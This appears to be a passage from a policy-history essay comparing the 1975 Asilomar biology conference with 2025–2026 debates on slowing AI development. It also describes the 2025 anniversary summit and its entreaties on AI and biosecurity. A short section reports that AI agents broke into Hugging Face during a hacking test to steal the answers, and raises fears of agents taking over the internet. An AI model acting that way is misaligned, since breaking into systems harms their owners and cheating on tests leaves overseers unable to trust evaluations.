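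More people signed after publication. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories by 30 July, and the policy researchers Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300.

The statement is closer to the 1974 moratorium letter than the 2023 pause letter was in one respect, because its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who, like Boyer and Cohen, were doing the work they were worried about. But the eleven biologists asked scientists to postpone particular experiments immediately, whereas the employees asked for research and diplomacy that might make a slowdown possible later, and signing did not require them to stop any of their work.

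The statement cites no historical precedent, but some signatories made comparisons in personal comments published with it. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, and Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about introducing it.

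John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a more practical reason for signing: to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If the staff of two companies would both welcome a joint slowdown, but each thinks the other wants to race, neither will propose one. A public statement signed by people from both companies removes that misunderstanding, though each company still has a reason to cheat. The biologists' 1973 vote to publish the Gordon Conference letter may have helped in the same way, by showing biologists that colleagues in other laboratories were worried too.

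Schulman also hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in remarks quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), saying he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". Biologists followed nearly the same sequence in 1974 and 1975, when they first held back voluntarily and then agreed on rules. Pachocki also thinks governments should make international coordination a top priority, which the biologists did not ask of them.

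### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to make AI more capable at a slower pace. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps build its own successors. His second is an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to steal the test's answers. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet, with damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

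His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and will need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
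3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and asked governments to require it of other companies. His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. The comparison explains what he means by access, but it makes his proposal sound stronger than it is. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot tell them to leave. Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Until a law prevents it, a company that invites METR in can presumably also ask it to leave.

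The essay also differs from the biologists on when to stop. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The biologists stopped much earlier, because of dangers nobody had observed. But their moratorium would still meet Amodei's standard of having a good use for the extra time, because they used it to assess the hazards and begin designing safer organisms.

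Amodei would let companies continue all their work, with enough time to make each model safe and for evaluators to confirm it. He says that this pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress will still seem fast. The biologists' moratorium stopped certain experiments completely for a time, while their other work continued. Amodei's version disrupts research less but is harder to verify, because an outsider can tell whether a laboratory has done a forbidden experiment more easily than whether a company has taken "adequate time".

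### How the other companies responded

The other companies were broadly supportive in public. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the July statement from their official accounts, according to Fist and Khan, and on the same day Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement. Stephanie Chan of Google, one of the signers, wrote that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had also publicly supported the ability to slow down. Altman and Musk then agreed with Amodei's call in September.

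These responses are stronger as opinions than as commitments. "May have to" leaves the timing open, and a leader can support the ability to slow down without ever using it. According to Axios, the leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single company can risk slowing down alone. Fortune reports that the companies instead wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at once.

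### What a company gains by citing inspectors

The precedents place the power to check in very different hands.

| Precedent | Who cited it | Who checks | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1975 meeting | Suleyman | Scientists, and later the NIH | Withhold research money |
| Nuclear inspection | Altman | An international agency | Inspect sites and report violations |
| Aviation safety | Amodei, June 2026 | A national regulator | Refuse to certify an aircraft |
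| Bank supervision | Amodei, September 2026 | Officials working inside the firm | Examine its business and order changes |

Inspection would help a company head who cites it mainly in dealing with rivals. Inspectors could tell the company whether its competitors were really slowing down, whereas the biologists at Asilomar could largely see for themselves what their peers were doing. Inspection backed by law also applies to companies whose leaders never wanted to slow down, so a cautious company no longer falls behind by being cautious.

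The 1975 model would also be hard to enforce on AI companies, because it depended on the NIH's power over research money. *Our Posthuman Future* (Fukuyama, 2002) describes how that power weakened in biology as private money grew. The first researcher to grow human embryonic stem cells used private funds because federal money could not pay for work that harmed embryos. Fukuyama concluded that a new regulator would need legal authority over all research, whoever paid for it. AI companies already get most of their money from investors and customers.

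Inspectors also make a leader more believable to the public. Isaacson recounts that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff mocked the 1975 meeting as the first time that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". The head of an AI company who proposed self-governance would invite the same criticism. In *The Road to Conscious Machines*, the computer scientist Wooldridge (2020) made a similar point about AI principles that concern distant dangers. He wrote that "it doesn't cost companies anything to sign up to them" and that signing is good publicity.

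A company head who asks for an aviation-style regulator gives up control of the rules, which the biologists largely kept. Brand (2009), in *Whole Earth Discipline*, thinks keeping that control was the best reason for holding the meeting. He argues that politicians would have written cruder rules and then found them almost impossible to change. He recalls that in 1977, when California's legislature was considering a law on recombinant DNA, Watson visited the state to tell the governor's staff and some legislators that they did not need one. A company that has asked for a regulator cannot easily make the same argument later, and it may have to delay a profitable product while officials test it.

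Inspections would burden AI companies only once there were inspectors, and a company can praise the IAEA for years while no such agency exists for AI. The biologists' voluntary moratorium restricted their work at once, because it needed no legislation. A company that wants to keep working therefore gives up less in the short run by citing the IAEA than by citing Asilomar, even though inspectors would be far more demanding if they ever came. This objection only partly applies to Amodei's first step, since Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for a law. But admitting evaluators does not by itself slow AI development, and the steps that would slow it still depend on other companies and governments.

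### Russell's testimony and other uses by officials

Officials seem to make little use of the Asilomar comparison, although the evidence is thin. Even Stuart Russell, who knows the 1975 meeting well, did not mention it in his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

Russell had used the example before, in his 2015 slides and in *Human Compatible* (2019). The book presents the biologists as a "very interesting historical precedent for cutting off research". It fairly summarizes the guidelines, the experiments the scientists ruled out and the NIH's later role. Elsewhere, however, Russell says the conference led to a moratorium on genetically modifying humans. Like Suleyman, he credits the biologists with addressing a subject they had deliberately excluded.

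Russell cites nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches as precedents in his testimony to the senators, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. Food safety experts had assured him that there are far more regulations on sandwiches than on AI. From these examples he draws the principle that a provider must show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it, and if the provider cannot, "so be it". He wants a new federal agency to be created, providers to be licensed, and systems to be taken off the market if they behave unacceptably, for example by copying themselves or breaking into other computers. He mentions the IAEA and the agencies for civil aviation and shipping as possible models for international coordination, and suggests an organisation comparable to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for safety research.

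Russell does not explain the change, but it was probably because his audience was different. In 2015 he was answering people who said that nobody can control research, and the biologists' self-restraint was a good counterexample. In 2023 he was asking legislators to act, and a story about scientists who avoided legislation would have weakened his case. He was already dissatisfied with voluntary promises. Four days after the major AI companies announced a set of them, he pointed out that they had committed only to giving "significant attention" to several kinds of unacceptable behaviour.

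Part of the reason may also have been technical. Russell told the senators that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would rule out only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. The biologists had guessed at many of their risks, but they could name the experiments that worried them and assign precautions to each.

One witness's written evidence cannot show how officials in general talk about AI. Senators' questions, other hearings and the speeches at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 may contain references to the 1975 Asilomar conference. The government chose to hold that summit at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes during the Second World War, so the site's symbolism came from computing. California's legislators used the name Asilomar in their resolutions to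 refer to the 2017 principles.

Former officials have cited the Asilomar biologists in books on other technologies, as Clarke did in writing about gene editing. In *Future War*, a book on new weapons, the retired US Air Force general Latiff (2017) lists the 1975 meeting among efforts to deal with the ethics of dangerous research, alongside the Nuremberg trials and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He writes that the guidelines were voluntary but "have been assiduously followed". He doesn't mention the NIH's power over funding, which gives policy makers the impression that scientists followed the rules without enforcement.

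## The 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar

Biologists returned to Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025, almost exactly fifty years after the original conference, for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers included Luis Campos, the historian who has traced how people invoke the 1975 meeting, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists Rice University, Stanford and the institute itself as hosts.

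About 300 people came, roughly twice as many as in 1975. Cobb, who joined the debates on biological warfare, writes that the organisers deliberately included women, social scientists, policy makers, and people from China and the Global South, neither of which was represented in 1975. Campaigners for and against genetically modified crops attended, as did members of Indigenous groups who want to control how others exploit their regions' genetic resources. A ballet company danced a piece about CRISPR. An installation in the chapel where the biologists had argued in 1975 played recently released tapes of the argument.

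A fifth of the participants were "next-generation leaders", younger researchers who also helped to organise and run the sessions. Cernea Clark gives their number as 60 and lists the five themes of the programme:

- pathogens research and biological weapons
- AI and biotechnology
- synthetic cells, which scientists would build from scratch
- biotechnologies beyond conventional containment, such as engineered microbes that people release into soil or water on purpose
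- the framing of biotechnology's futures, including who benefits and who decides

The organisers of the 1975 meeting had kept weapons off the programme, and the 2025 organisers included them to correct that. Human genetic engineering, also excluded in 1975, again received almost no attention, and Cobb heard no debate about it.

### AI as a tool for biologists

The AI theme concerned AI used in biotechnology. Participants discussed systems that learn from biological data and can predict how a protein behaves or design a new one. Many hoped for new medicines, and some feared that somebody would use such a system to design a pathogen. The theme did not cover whether companies should pause the training of their most powerful models or, as the 2017 conference had, how to control superintelligence. The subject was closer to that of the 1975 meeting, because the danger was still a harmful organism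 or molecule, though AI was a new way to make one.

Other people did use the anniversary to discuss AI more broadly. Earlier that month, the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a session on Asilomar's legacy, subtitled "Who is in the room when we talk about AI?" One speaker was Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan. According to the Ford School's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025), she argued that the 1975 meeting had taught scientists to treat technical knowledge as the most important thing in a controversy, and that they therefore neglected questions such as who would own the new technology and how it would affect farming. The Ford School wrongly adds that only scientists attended in 1975. Lawyers and journalists were also there, but they had no say in the agenda, so the mistake doesn't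 undermine her argument.

Cobb also thinks that a technology should be debated before it becomes a commercial reality, and that this time has passed for AI in general because large financial interests are already involved. This is his own lesson from the two meetings, and the summit produced no statement to that effect.

Opinions differed widely even on the narrower subject. Jon Cohen covered the summit for *Science*, and Wain-Hobson's hostile commentary, *Spineless. Again*, quotes much of Cohen's report. Yana Bromberg of Emory University, the Stanford bioengineer Russ Altman and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale chaired the AI theme. Bromberg described some participants as "super rosy" about AI and others as convinced that "we're going to blow up the world". Altman doubted that AI would help anyone make a biological weapon, because there were "way easier ways to wreak havoc".

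### Twenty-seven entreaties and no closing statement

In 1975 Berg needed one statement by noon on the last day. The 2025 summit covered too many subjects for a single statement, and Cobb writes that participants soon saw they could not agree even on a position paper for each theme. Instead they produced nearly 30 outlines, which they discussed online after going home. The organisers called the results "entreaties", defining an entreaty as "an endorsed and earnest request for consideration". They avoided the words "declaration" and "statement" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail.

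Drafting, revision and endorsement took three months. The organisers published an entreaty if at least 10 per cent of attendees, or about 30 people, agreed to be named as its authors or endorsers. On 2 June Campos announced at Rice that 27 entreaties had reached this threshold, and Rice News reports that the university's library now keeps them as a public reference.

| | 1975 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
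| People present | About 150 | A little over 150 | About 300 |
| Subject | Safety of recombinant DNA experiments | AI in general | Biotechnology, including AI used in it |
| How a text passed | Show of hands on the last day | Support from at least 90 per cent of participants | Endorsement by at least 10 per cent of attendees |
| Result | One statement | 23 principles | 27 entreaties |

The new procedure dealt with a fault in the old one. Stanley Cohen had objected in 1975 to voting on a text he had not seen, whereas anyone who endorsed an entreaty had weeks to read it. The low threshold also protected minority opinions, which the 90 per cent rule of 2017 had excluded. But it makes the entreaties much weaker evidence of what biologists think. An entreaty could have passed even if nine out of ten attendees had declined to sign it, and two contradictory entreaties could both have passed.

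Some authors avoided contradiction by taking no side. Two entreaties deal with genetic engineering in conservation, including claims that scientists can bring back extinct animals. Cobb says both set out the arguments and express the hope that cooperation will overcome the differences. He finds the entreaties on specific dangers more detailed, and thinks they were meant for governments, funders and leading scientists. The broader ones, on subjects such as community laboratories, seem to him written mainly for people who already agree.

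According to Cohen, the participants agreed that there should be red lines around research into biological weapons and "mirror life", meaning bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They reached no consensus on AI, synthetic cells, dangerous pathogens or engineered bacteria for farms.

The political setting made agreement on risk harder. The new US administration was making deep cuts to research funding as the participants met, and *On Trust*, a participant's essay from the MIT Media Lab, describes "an atmosphere of looming crisis, anxiety, and even fear". Paul Friedrichs, who had run the White House office for pandemic preparedness under President Biden, asked the people drafting statements to "highlight the promise of these technologies". Wain-Hobson took this as a request to play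 down the dangers. That reading is a little harsh, since Friedrichs had asked for a careful balance, but scientists who fear for their grants do have a reason to say less about what might go wrong. The cuts also left the entreaties without a funder waiting to adopt them, whereas Berg could count on the NIH to make recommendations a condition of funding.

### What the AI entreaty proposes

Cobb calls the entreaty on AI the most detailed of the 27. In *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, Bromberg and her co-authors expect AI to greatly speed up useful discoveries, but warn that it could increase the risk of accidents and help people who want to do harm. Their proposals grew partly out of a working group that divided the making of a biological product into stages: access to data, development of the algorithm, synthesis of the molecule, and use. The group wanted different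 rules at each stage because each has its own risks.

Several of the proposals concern synthesis, the stage at which a design on a computer becomes a physical substance. Biologists often order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins. AI weakens this check because it may design a harmful molecule that does not closely resemble any known one. The proposals therefore include "AI-resilient" screening that could catch new harmful molecules as well as known ones. To do this, a company would have to judge what an unfamiliar molecule might do, which is much harder than finding a match.

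They also want companies to log orders confidentially, using "selective revelation". In such schemes the records normally stay sealed, and an investigator with good reason can open only the relevant part. That would help to trace a dangerous order without exposing every customer's research plans. Because the DNA trade is international, governments would still have to decide what counts as a good reason.

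The proposal closest to the 1975 approach is a tiered system of "data access levels", inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. Rice News describes the tiers as sorting AI models by the risk they pose. Other researchers have since applied the idea to the data from which models learn. In both versions, riskier models or data would face stricter controls, much as the biologists matched containment to the estimated risk of an experiment.

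The proposal acknowledges that the system would not be enough by itself and adds measures such as watermarks, encryption, identity checks on users, and warnings about users whose behaviour raises concern. It also acknowledges that many of the safeguards under discussion still need to be developed or properly evaluated. Technical solutions would need regulations, incentives to follow them, and some agreement between countries whose rules now differ. The working group on data access had a recent example of a safeguard failing. Within a month of the publication of one open biological model, a user had restored data that its developers had excluded for safety.

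### From data access levels to a proposed law

More than 100 researchers endorsed the AI entreaty, over three times the number it needed but only about a third of the attendees. Other papers soon began to cite it in support of their proposals. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, introduce their scheme by noting that an international group of researchers at the anniversary conference "endorsed data controls". That is true but selective, since the entreaty offered data access levels as one consideration among several. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, say more exactly that they are expanding on the entreaty's call. Four of them had endorsed it, including Imperiale and Russ Altman.

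*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting biological data into five tiers. The lowest covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. Controls would apply to a narrow set of newly created data and become stricter as the estimated risk rises. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would bring their programs to a secure computing system and take away only results that someone had checked. During a serious outbreak, the authorities would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen causing it, because fast sharing can then do a great deal of good.

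Bloomfield and colleagues borrowed the name of their tiers from the biosafety levels but stress that the two systems have no other connection. Like the 1975 organisers, they are open about how much they are guessing. They assume that a model's abilities depend closely on the kind of data it learned from, and accept that they would have to revise the tiers if models could gain the same abilities from less sensitive data. They call the tiers a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses for others to test.

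The comparison with containment no longer holds once data gets out, because a copied file stays just as useful, whereas a weakened bacterium was supposed to die if it escaped from the laboratory. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues want controls in place before the data becomes generally available to AI developers. Their plan can do little about data that scientists have already published.

### The protein designers' agreement of 2024

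A year before the summit, scientists who use AI to design proteins had drawn up an agreement. According to OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons*, the signatories believed that the technology's benefits far outweighed its potential for harm. They wanted to regulate the use of equipment that makes new genetic material, rather than suppress the development or distribution of AI. David Baker of the University of Washington, who helped bring about the agreement, said that a protein design does nothing until someone synthesises DNA to move it into the real world, "and that is the appropriate place to regulate".

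This plan is narrower than the AI entreaty, which also calls for safeguards on data and models. Baker's approach leaves researchers free to share their software and relies heavily on the DNA makers. Its advantage is a single checkpoint that every physical product must pass. The entreaty calls for several weaker checkpoints, so that if one fails, another may still catch the problem.

The agreement seems comparable to Asilomar because leading practitioners of a young field set terms for their own work before any known disaster. But nobody paused their research, and Baker's case for the agreement is based on how protein design works, not on the 1975 precedent. It is unclear whether the signatories, or the people at a follow-up workshop in January 2025, saw themselves as repeating Asilomar.

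Support for controls on synthesis has since spread to the AI companies. In 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman and more than 50 others wrote to the US Congress to ask for safeguards on synthetic DNA and RNA, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats*. Biologists and company heads therefore now agree on at least one place to intervene, though most of the work of complying would fall on others.

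### The press and the veterans of 1975

The organisers again admitted journalists on conditions. Reporters had to register, and the organisers encouraged them to publish nothing until the summit ended. Participants could declare any working discussion off the record. *Science*, *Nature*, *The Economist*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker* all had people there, according to Cobb.

Much of the coverage was about how familiar the questions were. On the anniversary itself, NPR introduced a report by Greenfieldboyce (2025), *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*, by saying that scientists were still dealing with the same kinds of questions. In another of Greenfieldboyce's NPR reports, republished by Michigan Public, Campos said that people reason about technologies in familiar ways even as the technologies change. Cobb noticed that scientists still used the same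 tricks of argument. One researcher offered to drink a mixture containing his synthetic microbe to show that it was safe, much as a scientist had told the 1975 meeting that he had swallowed his own engineered bacteria without ill effects.

The BBC interviewed Parthasarathy, who was more suspicious of such meetings. In the Ford School's *Scientists meet for the 50 year anniversary of genetic science conference* (2025), she suggests that they let scientists present themselves as responsible and so argue that outside control is unnecessary.

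Veterans of the original meeting tended to admire it and doubt that anyone could repeat it. The molecular biologist Richard Roberts, who attended both meetings, told *Science* that the first had been "really good" and that its organisers had acted for the right reasons. He was "a bit disappointed" by the second, mainly because he saw no clear agenda. Roy Curtiss, who had stopped his experiments in 1974, told NPR that the 1975 participants knew they were doing something unique, because scientists were judging their own work and its effect on society.

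Roberts's complaint is fair if an Asilomar meeting is supposed to end in a decision. The biologists in 1975 could reach one because they had a single technique to discuss and a moratorium to lift. In 2025 no moratorium was in place, and some of the technologies participants discussed did not exist yet. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had joined a call for a moratorium on mirror life, spoke of "safeguarding technologies that barely exist right now".

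Imperiale, who was not at the 1975 meeting, thinks a similar one would be hard to hold now. The tools are cheap and widespread, the stakes are higher, and he no longer believes that researchers alone should decide how science proceeds. Yet three months after the summit, he and Casadevall called the 1975 rules "a remarkable success story" and urged scientists to keep to the principles behind them. The two opinions are compatible, since a procedure can work well for a small field and be no use to a large one.

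### "Move fast, don't ask questions"

The most detailed criticism came from an attendee, Naomi Kosmehl, who works for Save Our Seeds, a European group critical of genetically modified crops, and had won a grant to attend as a next-generation leader. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar": Move fast, don't ask questions*, Kosmehl (2025) says she expected scientists to examine fifty years of biotechnology and take responsibility for the risks of their own work, but found them preoccupied with the public's lack of trust in them. Some working groups turned into discussions of how to lobby ministers with success stories. Younger participants wanted community laboratories and fairer sharing of benefits, but by her account nobody asked why people had lost trust.

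One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". When somebody proposed refusing money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because its projects might have military uses, people laughed politely and one replied that this would leave them with no projects. One group proposed safety levels for engineered organisms in the open environment, then suggested renaming the levels because the word "safety" left out the benefits.

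She was no more impressed by the work on AI. The organisers had planned four working groups, but only two met. Some participants thought AI was hype, others already used it and worried about what strangers might do with their open tools, and a few opposed any regulation. These details are believable because Rice News also names two AI groups and describes proposals much like the ones she heard. Her anonymous quotations show that some participants held these views, but not how many.

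Her best observation is that scientists spoke mostly of "bad actors" outside their own circles, and seldom of harm that might come from their own laboratories. In 1975 the participants had focused on accidents in their own laboratories. The AI entreaty partly fits her description. It mentions accidents, but screening, sealed logs and checks on users are mainly ways of stopping or catching someone else.

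Kosmehl's contrast with the past is less convincing. The lawyer Alexander Capron told NPR that the scientists of 1975 queued for the payphone during breaks, mostly to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard of. They had come because of the dangers, he said, but were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be". They still accepted rules despite their enthusiasm. Unlike the participants of 2025, they had a deadline and feared legislation.

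The French campaign group Inf'OGM published a similar verdict that October. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, argues that the lack of a joint statement was not an admission of failure, because it suited a rush forward dominated by economic interests. She also complains that participants accepted new technologies without questioning whether they should exist or raising the idea of a moratorium. That complaint goes too far, given the agreement on mirror life that Cohen reported. Bossu herself describes an entreaty stating that the risks of some experiments far outweigh the benefits, and that scientists should draw "red lines" they will not cross. She is more convincing when she notes that the recommendations are not binding. She relies on Kosmehl for what happened in the sessions, so the two articles are not independent accounts.

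Wain-Hobson thought the participants had chosen an easy target. Mirror life is probably a decade away and few people defend it, whereas virologists have already made dangerous new viruses in gain-of-function experiments. Cobb confirms that participants barely discussed such experiments, but he says the organisers had explicitly proposed the subject. Unlike the deliberate omission of weapons in 1975, this omission therefore reflected the participants' lack of interest more than a decision to exclude the subject.

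### The organisers and the charge of exclusivity

Critics had objected to the guest list before the summit opened. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, pointed out that only registered participants could attend and that the organisers had turned away at least one critic who was a practising scientist. They also distrusted the sponsors, including the drug company Amgen. The organisers had stated that funders had "no direct influence or impact" on the summit's design or aims, but Stevens and Newman replied that scientists often fail to notice such influence on themselves.

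By 24 February, with the meeting under way, 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed an open statement. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that they rejected the summit as "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain". They wanted governments to regulate biotechnology after a debate open to all sectors of society. Science for the People had sent the 1975 meeting a similar letter from outside while the scientists were at work.

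The organisers do not seem to have answered the open statement directly, though their descriptions of the summit come closest to a reply. In his opening address, Campos called the participants an "extraordinary and improbable assembly" whom the organisers had brought together to grapple with criticisms of the first meeting. Endy told NPR that they had purposely recruited younger people from all over the world. They also held a separate public programme on the first afternoon. The Pacific Grove Chamber of Commerce's *Spirit of Asilomar* invites people to revisit the 1975 conference through conversations and art before the expert meeting begins.

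Some who attended found this persuasive. A next-generation leader writing for NC State University says critics faulted the 1975 meeting for leaving out the public, ethicists and community leaders, and that the 2025 conference was meant to correct this. An African participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter welcomed the inclusion of Africa, which had been absent in 1975. The organisers also admitted Kosmehl and groups opposed to some uses of genetic engineering, which suggests that they did not screen out all dissent.

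The 2025 guest list was more varied than the one in 1975, but participation was still by invitation. Kosmehl reports that most participants worked in biotechnology and had trained in the United States, and that those from the Global South had no part in designing the working groups. The public could look at the history on Sunday afternoon but could not join the discussions that produced the entreaties. The organisers had addressed the complaint that the wrong people were in the room in 1975, but the signatories of the open statement objected to letting any such group take the lead.

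Campos has since written about a case closer to what they wanted. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* introduces his 2026 essay on the hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976, where a protester held up a sign reading "No recombination without representation!" The city responded by setting up a citizen-led review board, which spent months writing guidelines for recombinant DNA research. Those policies helped make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology.

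## What speakers meant and which parts of 1975 they left out

People have used the 1975 meeting for at least six purposes in debates about AI. The simplest is to ask AI researchers to meet. Crowcroft did this on his slide in 2026, and Michael Hadjiargyrou did so that October in a letter to Newsday, *Convene before AI runs amok* (2026). Neither could tell from the comparison alone what such a meeting would decide.

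Calls for a pause are rarer than the headlines suggest. Rogers compared the letters of 1974 and 2023 but concluded that there was plenty of time. The pause became more prominent in October 2026, after heads of AI companies had begun asking for a slowdown. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for NPR, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' guide, and described the difficulty as "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does". "Gene editing" seems to be a loose name for recombinant DNA here, since biologists could not easily edit a gene in place until decades later.

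A third group wants AI researchers to write their own rules. Quartz, for example, recommended an industry-wide agreement. Russell also fits in this group, since he cited the biologists in a 2015 slide to show that researchers can restrain themselves. Other writers, such as Nazir, cite 1975 as proof that rules and progress are compatible. That claim is about what happened after the meeting, so it depends much more on the NIH Guidelines than on the four days at Asilomar.

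The name can also serve as a credential. Doudna wanted Berg and Baltimore at Napa for their "stamp of credibility", and the organisers of the 2017 AI conference may have chosen the site for a similar reason. This use depends on the audience's respect for the 1975 meeting and requires hardly any knowledge of it.

Finally, some people cite the meeting as a warning, though they disagree about what went wrong. McElheny feared that alarm would damage research, as it nearly had in the 1970s. Blue and Hogan feared that experts would again settle the important questions before the public heard about them. Following McElheny's warning would mean keeping the argument calm and leaving much of it to scientists, which is close to what Blue and Hogan object to.

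### Opposite policies from the same meeting

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites the biologists in support of regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Its supporters assume that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

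Abiri brings up the biologists late in the article, when he answers an argument about safety research. Some researchers say they can learn how advanced AI fails only by experimenting with the most advanced models, so rules that restrict development would keep them from the systems they need to study. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and drift from their goals, and still struggle to fix them. He thinks they lack a theory of how to make AI do what people intend. Regulators could require staged releases and tests in which people try to make a system misbehave, which would give researchers more orderly opportunities to learn.

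Abiri's example is 1975. The scientists declared a voluntary moratorium, met to assess the risks and developed tiers of containment, and decades of research followed "without a single documented public health incident". The example suits his point, since biologists kept working with organisms they thought might be dangerous. But Abiri wants mandatory rules, and his main text describes only voluntary ones, so an opponent of regulation could accept all of it and conclude that AI researchers should be left alone. He mentions in a footnote that the scientists' recommendations became the basis of official American guidelines.

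The Ukrainian news agency UNN drew roughly that conclusion in *A balance between progress and security* (2025), a fiftieth-anniversary article based on a report by the Italian agency ANSA. The article credits scientists with "a model of self-regulation of science without politicians" and presents Asilomar as a model for AI. It gives nearly the same sequence as Abiri: a moratorium, a meeting and a set of safety rules. It says that representatives of government institutions were at the meeting but does not mention the NIH. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who said that what the biologists did is "a good model to study". Hinton's remark does not commit him to keeping politicians out.

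Abiri and UNN reach opposite policy conclusions because they make different assumptions about who, if anyone, enforced the rules. Neither explains this in the main text, so each can assume whatever suits the argument.

UNN has a good case about what the organisers hoped for. Stevens and Newman quote Baltimore telling an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he was sure would be too constricting. He acknowledged that this left scientists stuck between self-interest and the public interest.

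The historian Susan Wright, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, describes a closer relationship with government. She writes that the organisers designed the meeting to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary safety controls. If she is right, a government agency was part of the plan from the beginning. The two accounts are consistent if the scientists wanted to avoid legislators but were content with an agency that knew and funded their work. AI companies have no such agency, so those who ask them to copy the biologists still need to say who would take the NIH's place.

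### Hadjiargyrou's letter

Hadjiargyrou's letter appeared on 5 October 2026, a few weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown. He argues that leaders should take the existential danger of AI seriously and that AI companies and scientists should organise a meeting like the one in 1975. He says they should also model their own rules on the Asilomar principles, especially as companies race towards "self-improving superintelligence". He recalls that the biologists aimed to create voluntary safety rules, although their worries were "mostly potential risks". He warns that people may be on a path to destruction if the AI field doesn't do the same.

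| Feature of 1975 | What Hadjiargyrou writes about it |
|---|---|
| A pause came first | Nothing |
| Leading practitioners of a small field took the lead | Molecular biologists convened the meeting |
| Participants met laboratory hazards with graded containment | The talks "centered on biohazards"; nothing about containment or grades |
| Organisers excluded weapons and human genetic engineering | Nothing |
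| Journalists attended under an embargo | Nothing |
| Lawyers warned of liability | Nothing |
| Eminent scientists voted against the statement | Nothing |
| A public funder made the rules binding | Nothing; he calls the rules voluntary |
| The NIH later relaxed the rules | Nothing; he says many of the principles are still in place |
| Commercial interest was already present | Nothing about 1975, though he mentions the race between AI companies |

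He cites only parts of two of the ten features. *Newsday* limits letters to 200 words, so it is understandable that he left out the embargo. His main argument is that if a potential danger justified a meeting in 1975, a danger he considers real must justify one now, and this does not depend on the features he omitted.

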